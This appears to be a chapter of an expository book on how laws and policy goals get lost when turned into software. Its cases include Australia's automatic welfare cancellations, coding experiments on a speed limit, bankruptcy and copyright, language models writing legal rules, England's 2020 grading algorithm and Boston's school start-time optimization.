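The government's notes on the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. Suppose Kim, who is two penalties into the zone, oversleeps and arrives at 2 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. The officer does not accept oversleeping as a reasonable excuse and records a failure. Under the new law, the officer should then consider whether four weeks without income is an appropriate response to arriving five hours late. But the system cancelled the payment as soon as the officer recorded the failure. At $715.10 a fortnight, the lowest rate the Ombudsman gives, Kim would lose $1,430.20.

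Each cancellation could look correct on its own. The new law still allowed an officer to cancel Kim's payment, so a tester who compared cases with outcomes would have found only permitted outcomes. The system left out a person's judgement, which is hard to formalize. This omission would have been easier to see across all the cases together, because the system never spared anyone whose excuse an officer had rejected, while officers who were free to spare people would presumably have spared some of them.

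The department told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The notes on the bill supported this. If the department is right, the programmers were correct to leave the system alone, and the mistake came earlier, when lawyers turned a modest request into a bill that gave officers broad discretion. The Ombudsman replied that parliament had still enacted that discretion. The notes also described sparing people a penalty that was not "the appropriate response" to their failure. The Ombudsman has the stronger argument, because an agency has to apply the law as parliament passed it.

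#### Why nobody connected the word with the program

The department's policy team knew that the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the lawyers knew too. The legal team drafted the amendment on the policy team's instructions and assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording would mean in practice. The legal team later said that the amendment had never been designed to support automated decisions.

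Each assumption was understandable. People who work with a system every day tend to forget that others have never seen it, and a lawyer can reasonably expect a client to know its own business. But noticing the conflict required combining the policy team's knowledge of the program with the lawyers' understanding of the word "may". Since neither team asked, each could take the other's silence as a sign that the wording matched the system. The department admitted that it had given no legal consideration to how the amendment would affect automated cancellations.

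Services Australia came close to catching the problem. When it received a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, the department wrote that the bill was supposed to support existing processes, and that it understood there would be no impact on Services Australia. This reply explained the department's intention but didn't answer the agency's question about what the change of wording would do. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman any record of its own analysis. The large bill, which included many other measures, went to parliament a month later.

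Quality assurance then missed the error for 17 months. The department tested each new release of the software against its business rules, the written instructions for how the system should behave. Nobody had updated those rules after the amendment, so a system that cancelled automatically would pass. The tests verified that the software followed the rules without validating the rules against the law. Staff did find other kinds of errors. In early 2024, for instance, routine checks found a fault that had wrongly penalized 73 job seekers, and a comparison of the business rules with the system's behaviour revealed another, dating from 2018, that had affected 88.

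Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without a legal basis. The Ombudsman doubted that it could have helped, because the agency assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. Training and reviews mostly concerned the decisions people made, such as whether an excuse was reasonable, and did not cover what the computer did next.

#### From discovery to repair

In September 2023 outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. Unlawful cancellations had continued for almost 27 months, and the department had known of the risk for more than a third of that time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but found that it should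 have acted on the March draft. The department first wrote to the people affected in June 2025.

*Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading and language.

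The department reviewed every case because it wanted to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, or about two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier belief that the amendment would leave practice unchanged. Reviewers working under public scrutiny in 2025 may have been more lenient than officers would have been in 2022, but even a much smaller share would have been a substantial change in practice.

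By the same date, 604 people had received an average of about $1,445, roughly the benefit for the four weeks they had lost. The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted compensation for other losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make another claim and find records that could be three years old, even though the agencies had caused the problem.

The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it in both reports. Its head, Duggan, wrote in the August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the "may" provision would stay suspended until the department had put safeguards in place, including human involvement in key decisions. He expected this in the first quarter of 2027. According to The Point (2026), the government has budgeted $44 million to repair the framework, most of it for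 human decision-makers.

The law that introduced "may" also required the department to draw up legal safeguards for automated decisions, known as the Digital Protections Framework. More than four years later, the framework is still a draft, on which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations consulted the public in September 2026. It nevertheless restarted two other paused penalties on 26 October. One cancels the payments of people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to.

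Welfare groups objected to the restart in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). In it, the head of Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy group, cited the group's estimate that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally. That estimate concerns the four-week rule, so those people are separate from the Ombudsman's 964. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about these cancellations but has not confirmed the number.

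## Experiments in which people turn the same rule into code

Researchers can test whether different programmers make the same mistakes by giving one rule to several people and comparing the programs they write. They have done this with a speed limit, a bankruptcy provision and parts of a copyright act. A benefit agency usually codes a law only once, so its failures don't allow this comparison.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

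A speed limit seems easy to program, because a car is either above the posted number or not. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue mock speeding tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks, and all were given the same record of a Toyota Prius's speeds on a commute and the speed limits along the route.

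The programmers' instructions varied by group. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". For the third group, the researchers wrote a specification that left less to the programmers' judgement. A computer scientist and an attorney checked it for accuracy, and the researchers explained it aloud to the group.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that some programs issued no tickets for the hour-long drive, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

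One cause was the sheer number of readings. A police officer with a speed gun catches a car at a single moment, so nobody needs to decide when one offence ends and the next begins. A sensor that records continuously forces the programmer to decide. Suppose the limit is 50 miles per hour and the sensor takes these readings, one per second:

    49   51   52   53   51   50   49   51   58   51

| What earns a ticket | Tickets |
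|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 7 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 2 |
| Any speeding during the trip | 1 |
| Each reading more than 5 over the limit | 1 |
| Each reading more than 10 over the limit | 0 |

Under the first rule, the number of tickets also depends on the equipment. A sensor that took every other reading would produce three or four tickets instead of seven for the same driving, but it would still detect two runs. Even the second rule is ambiguous, since a programmer could reasonably treat a two-second dip below the limit as part of one offence.

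Some of the speeding wasn't the driver's choice, because the car exceeded the limit on hilly roads even with cruise control set exactly to the limit. Police officers usually allow a margin of 5 to 10 miles per hour, and the students found, especially in the group that followed the letter of the law, that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she agreed on condition that she could add an exemption for herself.

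The spread isn't an error rate, because the law doesn't specify which count is right. The participants were also students doing an assignment, with no traffic authority to consult. A professional could have asked one whether consecutive readings counted as one offence, but only after noticing the ambiguity. The researchers recommended that the responsible authority write a specification and test the software rigorously.

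### A bankruptcy rule with three kinds of debt

To count errors, researchers need a rule with an agreed answer. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) uses an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code on debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child support, and student loans. A student loan can still be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and the debtor's dependants. Courts disagree about what hardship means, but they all consider each kind of debt separately.

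Fifteen teams each built a tool that asks debtors about their situation and predicts how the provision applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience. Only two tools, one from each group, gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt.

A common fault was to stop at the first "yes". Take Dana, an invented debtor who owes both child support and a student loan:

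    Correct tool:  child support? yes → must still be paid
                   student loan?  yes → ask about undue hardship
    Faulty tool:   child support? yes → must still be paid → end

Dana never learns that she might get relief from her loan. Each of the three kinds of debt can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The faulty tool works for the four with at most one kind of debt and fails for the other four, so a team that tested one kind of debt at a time would miss the fault.

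Several teams misread the law and thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school. One pair of computer scientists remarked that this "doesn't seem right" but accepted it because it seemed to follow from the text. Computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes on legal research, compared with 31 minutes for law students.

#### What the programmers didn't receive

Several of the law students explained the rule correctly, but their teams still built faulty tools. Explaining the design aloud often failed, so most of them wrote an outline of questions with instructions for each answer. Many outlines left out whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes", or what it should do about people with several debts, so the programmers had to guess. One law student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt.

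The programmers then followed the outline even when their partners asked for something else. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they left the tool as it was.

Testing might have caught such errors, but in three of the six mixed teams the law student took no part in it. In another case a test exposed an error, but the error didn't reappear when the programmer tried slightly different answers, and the law student agreed to submit the tool. The programmers verified the software against the outline, but only the law students could have validated it against the law, and they were absent or relied on the programmers' judgment.

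#### Undue hardship and the poverty line

Most American courts judge undue hardship by the Brunner standard. Debtors must prove that they couldn't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that their situation is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Other courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

None of the computer science teams recognized that the phrase "undue hardship" needed legal interpretation. Six of their tools asked users whether it applied to them. Two teams used a disability-law definition that concerns employers, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy.

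The law students knew that the phrase was ambiguous, but they believed that a computer needed a sharp boundary. Many of them replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 a year for a household of four. An invented family shows the difference:

    Income                              $34,000
    Loan payments                        $4,000
    Left to live on                     $30,000
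    Cost of a minimal standard          $33,000

The family earns more than the poverty line, so the tool finds no hardship. Under the first part of the Brunner standard, a judge would ask whether the family could live on what remains after the loan payments. The family is $3,000 short, so the judge could find that part satisfied. Courts have cancelled the loans of many people who were not in poverty.

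Another tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although courts allow debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet. Five of the six mixed teams produced a stricter test than judges apply, and the sixth referred users to a lawyer. In these teams, the legal expert introduced the distortion to help the programmer.

#### Confidence and sample size

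Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks record their tool's answer as the official outcome of a case, but all six law students refused. Two of the computer scientists who refused had discussed the law at length with their partners, and one of those two belonged to the mixed team with the correct tool.

The samples behind the two success rates, one in six and one in nine, are too small to show that adding a lawyer makes no difference. One more success would have doubled the mixed teams' rate to 33 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for one success in six runs from under 1 percent to about 64 percent. The recordings of the teams at work are more informative than the success rates, because they show how a correct understanding of the law was lost as the teams turned it into a program.

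The successful mixed team seems to have benefited from its law student, who kept returning to the statute, learned how the code was organized and finally wrote the instructions as if–then statements. The successful computer science team seems to have benefited from one partner doubting the other's reading and checking it. None of the five computer scientists who worked alone produced a correct tool, perhaps because they had no partner to disagree with them.

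The teams finished this task and a warm-up exercise within four and a half hours. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to a hackathon or a small nonprofit and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. But more time does not guarantee that specialists will understand each other. The lawyers and policy staff behind Australia's automatic payment cancellations misunderstood each other despite having more than two years to compare their assumptions.

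### Three coders and the Copyright Act

If meaning gets lost between lawyers and programmers, lawyers could write the code themselves. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested this with three legally trained research assistants and Australia's Copyright Act 1968. The assistants used Turnip, a programming language with symbols for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions. A coder first defines terms, which are statements that can be true or false, then combines them in if–then rules.

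In the first week, the three independently coded four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as copying for research or study. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms. Then they separately coded three other sections of the Act. The researchers compared each pair of coders with a measure called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

    similarity = items that both coders wrote ÷ average number of items per coder

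If one coder writes 60 terms, another writes 40 and they have 10 in common, their similarity is 10 divided by the average of 50, or 20 percent. The researchers also calculated similarity after tidying the code, for instance by removing words like "the" from names and putting verbs in the present tense.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
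| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In their introduction, Witt and colleagues present the rise from 4.27 to 57.64 percent as greater similarity between the coders' rules, thanks to technical validation (checking that code follows the language and the project's conventions). But their results show that these figures are for the terms, before any tidying. The coders had just spent two hours agreeing on terms, so it is unsurprising that they used more of the same ones. The rules as written remained almost entirely different. Only one pair of coders had any in common, probably a single rule, judging by the number they wrote.

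*ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about a conference talk on the experiment, makes the same objection about the terms. *ICAIL 2021* also points out that different code may still behave identically. Suppose three coders formalize an exception for "research or study":

    Coder 1:  research OR study   → exception applies
    Coder 2:  research            → exception applies
              study               → exception applies
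    Coder 3:  research AND study  → exception applies

The first two programs always give the same answer. The third denies the exception to a student who does no research. But every pair scores 100 percent for terms and 0 percent for rules, so the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless difference in style from a serious legal error.

The blogger would have given all three coders the same interpretation of the Act and tested whether their programs followed it. Witt and colleagues don't say how well the code matches the law because they hold that only the courts can settle what a statute means. The blogger answers that people apply laws all the time before any court has interpreted them. The blogger has the better argument for an experiment on translation, since even a mistaken interpretation would work as long as all the coders started from it.

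Some of the differences that Witt and colleagues describe are clearly not just stylistic. The Act lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote a rule that, taken literally, means anyone deciding the question has considered them. A program with this rule would not flag a decision-maker who ignored the effect on the market for the work. Only one of the three printed rules includes how substantial the copied part is, although the other two coders may have put this in a separate rule.

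Three people can't represent lawyers in general, as the researchers acknowledge. These three had also worked together before and shared naming conventions, so strangers might have differed even more. Because they coded different sections each week, some of the change could be due to the text rather than the meeting.

### Language models as coders

Language models can now write such programs too. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 turned four short statements into code. One program worked. The other three ran and at first passed as correct, but were wrong. One contained a check that passed because it had nothing to examine. Another measured distance without altitude, so that a point 400 kilometres directly above another counted as zero metres away. In a warm-up exercise, the model also called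 a function that didn't exist, but that mistake was easy to catch because the code wouldn't run. Four statements and one old model are weak evidence about current systems, and according to the paper, newer models should do better.

Work from 2025 was more optimistic, with reservations. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports strong performance on tax cases when people had already translated the statutes by hand. It also found that larger models were much better at doing the translation themselves. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) argues that legal text is particularly suited to translation into code because its obligations, exceptions and definitions have well-defined logical connections. The bankruptcy provision also has such connections, but 13 of 15 human teams got them wrong.

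In *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), rules that language models extracted from policy documents aligned closely with human baselines. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the humans read the documents. Bae (2026) objects in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that a program can score well just by sharing the grader's reading of the law. A correct program would usually have lost marks if one of Escher and colleagues' teams had graded it.

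Bae instead compared the output of programs with Korean listed companies' disclosures of whether they were small or medium enterprises, a status defined by law. The data cover 10,901 firm-years, each representing one company in one year. The programs matched the disclosures in 83 to 86 percent of cases, and in 89 to 90 percent once the programs included one transitional provision, a rule for how a change in the law applies to people or companies already covered by the old version.

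Suppose a new law lowers the revenue limit for small companies from 100 to 80 but lets companies that already have small-company status keep it for three years. In the second year, a company that already had the status and has revenue of 90 still counts as small, while a new company with the same revenue does not. A program that contains only the new limit misclassifies the first company, even though it applies that limit correctly.

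Four language models also wrote rules for Bae's test from different selections of the legal text. No selection was consistently better across all four models. Companies can misjudge their own status, so some of the remaining disagreements may be due to errors in the records rather than in the programs.

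## Requests that contain several goals

The people and language models in these experiments each had one rule to translate. Many requests contain several competing goals, such as "save money, but be fair about it", and the modeller has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Stanford's vaccine formula did this by adding up points for age, job and state guidance. Other methods can pick a different plan from the same list.

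### Four ways to combine goals

Suppose a school district has three plans and scores each from 0 to 10 on savings and on fairness:

| Plan | Savings | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

B is a sensible candidate, since neither A nor C beats it on both goals.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Let *w* be the weight on savings, between 0 and 1, with the rest going to fairness:

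    maximize   w × savings + (1 − w) × fairness

    A: 10w      B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4      C: 10(1 − w)

Weighting the goals suits a stakeholder who can say how much of one they would trade for another. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a school principal who wants one objective to have twice the weight of another, but adds that most people describe their wishes far less precisely.

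A stakeholder is more likely to ask for "a balance" between savings and fairness. Plan B seems to fit this request, but no weighted sum selects it. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so A or C always scores at least 5, while B scores 4. Equal weights look like the obvious way to express "balance", but they produce a tie between A and C, the two most lopsided plans. A modeller who adjusts the weights to find a compromise will see the result switch directly from C to A as *w* passes 0.5, and may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists. If B scored 6 on both goals instead of 4, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

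Maximizing the worst-off goal does select B:

    maximize   the smaller of savings and fairness

    A: 0      B: 4      C: 0

The same formula suits a request like "nobody should do badly", with people's scores in place of the goals. Its drawback is that only the lowest score counts. If the district adds a plan D with 3 for savings and 9 for fairness, B still wins, although D is only one point worse on savings and five points better on fairness. The result also depends on the units. If the district doubled all the savings scores, B would have 8 and 4, D would have 6 and 9, and D would win.

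"Above all" calls for a strict priority order:

    maximize savings; if several plans tie, choose the fairest of them

Taken literally, a request for savings "above all" makes fairness count only in a tie, which few people who say "above all" intend. Under that reading, plan A wins with 10 for savings and 0 for fairness, and it would still win against a plan with 9.9 for savings and 10 for fairness.

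"At least" and "no more than" call for a hard limit on one goal while the solver optimizes another:

    maximize fairness, subject to savings ≥ 4

A and B meet this limit, and B is fairer. With a limit of 5, only A remains and fairness drops to 0. With a limit of 11, no plan remains. Combining several reasonable limits can also rule out every plan. This often happens in school zone design, according to *Optimization Meets Participation*, and people then have to agree on which limits to relax.

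### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19. These included GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and A levels, which universities use to choose students. The education secretary announced that pupils would instead receive the grades they would most likely have achieved. A written statement to parliament five days later contained two goals, which the exams regulator, Ofqual, summarizes in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Results should draw on a range of evidence about the pupils, including mock exams and coursework, and the distribution of grades should follow a similar pattern to other years.

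The goals soon came into conflict. Teachers' own grades would have raised the share of A*, the top A-level grade, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. The share at B or above would have gone from 51.1 to 65 percent. Ofqual dealt with this by turning the usual distribution into something close to a hard limit, which it applied to each school separately. The algorithm worked roughly like this:

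1. For each subject, teachers gave every pupil the grade they thought the pupil would have achieved, and ranked the pupils.
2. The model predicted how many of the school's pupils would get each grade. It started from the school's past results in the subject and corrected them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. The exam boards gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
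4. If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both this year's entry and the past data, the model put more weight on the teachers' grades. For very small groups Ofqual considered those grades the most reliable evidence available.

A hypothetical school has 20 chemistry pupils. In the past, 10 percent of its chemistry pupils got an A, 40 percent a B and 50 percent a C. This year's pupils did about as well in earlier exams as their predecessors had.

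| Grade | Pupils, according to teachers | Pupils, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 10 |

Priya is third in the ranking. Her teacher gave her an A, but the two As go to the pupils above her, so she gets a B. Seven of the 20 pupils end up a grade lower than their teachers proposed. An excellent mock exam could have helped Priya only by moving her up the ranking, which would have pushed a classmate down. If the whole class had worked harder than any previous class, their grades would have been the same. The government had asked for evidence about pupils' work, but that evidence determined only their order within the class. In a class of four, her teacher's grade would have counted for much more.

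According to Ofqual's summary, the government's statement did not require every school to repeat its own results. Limiting only the national distribution of grades would have left room for an unusually good class at a school with a poor record. But without a common exam, or time to train thousands of schools to grade alike, Ofqual could not tell whether the third-best chemist at one school was better than the third-best at another. Past results provided a way to compare schools, although they came from different pupils.

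Ofqual standardized grades mainly for fairness within the year group, since otherwise a pupil's grade would depend on how generous the school had been. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Research also suggested that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades, so Ofqual gave the rankings a lot of weight. Ofqual also wanted employers and universities to trust the results, and told head teachers in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that the adjusted grades would "carry the same currency" as those of other years.

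These are serious reasons, but Ofqual's accuracy figures were less reassuring than they looked. In a test on 2019 data, predictions were right to within one grade for more than 90 percent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. In 2020, 96.4 percent of final A-level and AS-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Priya's B counts as a success in both figures. The algorithm lowered about 39 percent of A-level grades, mostly by a single grade, and a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

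The limit still allowed the share of A-level grades at A or above to rise by 2.4 percentage points, partly because teachers' optimistic grades counted for more in small classes. Ofqual could have combined the two goals by extending the small-class rule, mixing teachers' grades with the model's predictions in larger classes too. This would have raised grades overall and given schools that graded generously more of an advantage.

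Before any pupil had a result, the writer of an email released in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021) warned that pupils would be judged on "their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", and that improving schools would suffer. Ofqual had published a factsheet and a short film about the model, but it held back the precise details until A-level results day, 13 August, so schools couldn't calculate in advance how the model would affect their own pupils. Pupils protested as soon as they saw their grades, and on 17 August the government gave up the limit, which had left little room for teachers' evidence. Pupils then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The share of A* grades must therefore have been at least the 13.9 percent that Ofqual had set out to avoid.

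### School start times in Boston

In Boston, one school bus can serve up to three schools each morning, but only if they start at different times. In 2017, 74 percent of the city's high-school students started before 8:00 a.m., although medical research links early starts to poor sleep and worse health in teenagers. Elementary schools often started late, and a third of their pupils finished after 4:00 p.m.

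Boston Public Schools began consulting families and staff in 2016. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) lists four main goals that came out of the consultation. The district wanted more high-school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and savings on buses that it could spend in classrooms. It wanted to achieve all of this equitably.

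Bertsimas and his colleagues, operations researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combined the goals in a weighted sum:

    minimize   weight₁ × cost₁ + weight₂ × cost₂ + …

Each penalty measures how badly a schedule does on one goal. Some penalties concern a single school, such as one for a high school that starts at 7:30. Others concern a pair of schools, such as one that is smaller if a bus can drop pupils at the first school and go straight on to the second. There are too many possible schedules to compare, so the program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the rest stay fixed, and repeats this with other schools until the schedule stops improving. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district chose a scenario labelled "Optimal".

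The district had also asked parents and staff to rate every possible start time from 1 to 7, and the researchers turned the answers into an average satisfaction score. They found that raising this score by one point could require dozens more buses. The average also hid deep disagreement, because every start time at every school had supporters and critics. The district therefore gave the score less weight and focused more on its broader goals. Its slides for the school committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), quote a parent who recommended taking preferences "largely off the table".

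#### What the plan would have changed

WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new start times. The first two rows come from Bertsimas and colleagues, and the rows on early starts by race come from WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017).

| Share of pupils | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school, starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
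| Elementary, finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White elementary, starting before 8:00 | 10% | Just under half |
| Black elementary, starting before 8:00 | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary, starting before 8:00 | 27% | Just under half |

The plan did very well on the goals the district had set, and it would have freed up to $18 million for classrooms. It would also have removed a racial gap in early elementary starts, but by making early starts more common in every group, including those already worse off. A measure of the difference between groups would show the same result if every group had improved. The results were better across all ages. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that about 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00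 and 9:00, a popular time. Before the plan, only 39 percent of white students did.

#### Two weeks of protest

The district published the new times in early December 2017. Some schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15, and some families with children at different schools would have to manage three bus schedules. More than 80 people signed up to complain at a school committee meeting on 13 December. WGBH reported that one mother said the district had asked parents what they wanted and then done what it wanted. Another, a single mother of five, asked who would pay for after-school care she already couldn't afford. An online petition gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

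The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic pupils. Parents at the Henderson school, which has such pupils, complained that it would open much earlier, according to WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times, parents push back* (2017). The choice of formula may explain the earlier start. Parents would understand a promised exception as a hard limit, but Bertsimas and colleagues gave such schools a preference score, which became one more term in the weighted sum. The program could therefore assign one school a bad time if the gains elsewhere were large enough.

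On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule. He stood by the goals in his letter but wrote that the new times had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*). The district kept the researchers' bus routes, which had taken 50 buses off the road.

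#### A faulty model or a real conflict

The modellers mostly saw a conflict between groups. Their article describes the algorithm as a way to decide by a standard the community has agreed on, rather than by "the political whims of special interest groups". Bertsimas later said, as quoted by K-12 Dive, that parents find it hard to see the big picture when their own children lose out.

The modellers won over at least one critic, Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had signed a newspaper article blaming the city's political process for the plan. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up only about 15 percent of those in Boston's public schools. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018), Ito wrote that he had come to think the plan was better for most people than the old schedule, and that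 he suspected the families who gained from it had paid less attention.

The protest was partly a defence of privilege, but Goodman notes that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a lawyers' committee for civil rights also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. If they were right, the plan could have given every racial group the same start times and still burdened some families far more than others.

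The list of goals also had a gap, because it did not include limiting change. The modellers knew how to include it. Their technical appendix explains how to add a cost for every school that moves away from its current time, and names this among the possibilities they had explored with the district. Such a cost would have given the solver a reason to avoid large shifts, though the choice of formula would still have mattered. Consider nine schools and two schedules:

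    Schedule 1:  nine schools move by 15 minutes each   → average 15, largest 15
    Schedule 2:  one school moves by 135 minutes,
                 eight don't move                       → average 15, largest 135

A school that moved its start time from 9:30 to 7:15 faced a change of 135 minutes. A weighted sum that includes the average change treats a schedule with changes this large as no more disruptive than one with the same average but smaller changes. A hard limit of, say, 60 minutes per school would rule out the schedule with the large changes, and so would a formula that minimizes the largest change. Ito similarly writes that the researchers could have added constraints against extreme cases, such as a school day that ended at 1:30 in the afternoon.

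The model therefore failed to capture what the district wanted on the size of the changes. Chang effectively admitted in the letter that the schedule had effects the district hadn't intended, and a better formula could have prevented at least the worst of them. But there was a real conflict over who should start early, because the buses couldn't bring everyone to school at the popular time, and when high schools moved later, many elementary schools had to move earlier. Goodman also points out that more stability would have meant less equity, so a limit on change would have protected families who already had good times.

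The consultation didn't reveal this conflict because the wishes it collected sounded compatible. Most parents supported later starts for high schools, but The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) found that few had understood what this would mean for younger children. A parent who likes later high school starts in general may not like them if they mean a 7:15 start for a six-year-old. Asking about each goal separately can't show what people would give up for it, which the weights are supposed to represent.

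Delarue and Martin, two of the Boston modellers, changed their method for their next school district, San Francisco. They worked with Zhen Lian on a program fast enough for policymakers to try out different schedules and see the trade-offs themselves. They report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that all 133 of the city's schools changed their times in 2021, saving more than $5 million a year. Martin's explanation of the Boston failure also seems to have shifted. Drossman and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that it failed because stakeholders felt excluded.

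That paper also contains an experiment on how much it helps to see proposals before settling on weights. A language model played stakeholders in a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and three possible start times. Each simulated stakeholder had a hidden formula for scoring schedules but talked like an ordinary parent or principal. A second language model had to find the schedule the stakeholder would like best. It succeeded 17 percent of the time after a single exchange, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at once, and 65 percent of the time after a conversation about successive proposals.

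Real parents may not have such a formula, even a hidden one. Each simulated conversation also involved only one stakeholder, and a method that finds one principal's favourite schedule doesn't determine whose favourite a district should adopt. San Francisco faced this difficulty again when it tried to use a composite score to choose which schools to close. In *Data Talk*, Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco argued that no single combination of the numbers could be fair, because people weigh the same goals differently across neighbourhoods and grade levels.

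## Conditions that nobody stated

The people who drew up Boston's goals didn't think to include a limit on how far a school's start time could move. People often leave out such conditions because they have never had to state them. A planner who draws bus routes by hand won't send a six-year-old across a four-lane road, so parents have no reason to ask for a rule against it. Speakers also leave out what they expect listeners to know already. Someone who asks for the cheapest way to get children to school doesn't add that the children should arrive before lessons start.

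A solver applies only the conditions it is given, and its search for the best solution tends to lead to one that violates the unstated ones. Suppose a district wants to carry 660 pupils in as few buses as possible. Each bus has 66 seats and picks up one pupil a minute, so the first child on board rides for about as many minutes as the bus has pupils.

| Longest ride allowed | Buses needed | Longest ride in the plan |
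|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 11 | 60 minutes |
| No limit stated | 10 | 66 minutes |

Longer rides save buses, so the solver uses all the time it is allowed. Without a limit on ride time, it lengthens the rides until it reaches the next constraint, here the number of seats. Linear models, in which the objective and constraints contain only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, behave the same way. If such a model of a real plan has a best solution, at least one best solution lies at a corner of the allowed region, where several limits meet. A missing condition does no harm if the objective already favours it. For example, a rule against pointless detours is unnecessary because they waste time that the solver could use to save a bus.

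### Louisville's school buses

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, was short of bus drivers. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes, and staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August. A new plan that gave families more choice of schools would add at least 100 routes. The district hired AlphaRoute, a company that grew out of the Boston project, to find start times and routes that needed fewer buses. The most detailed account of what followed is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the school board commissioned and released in March 2024.

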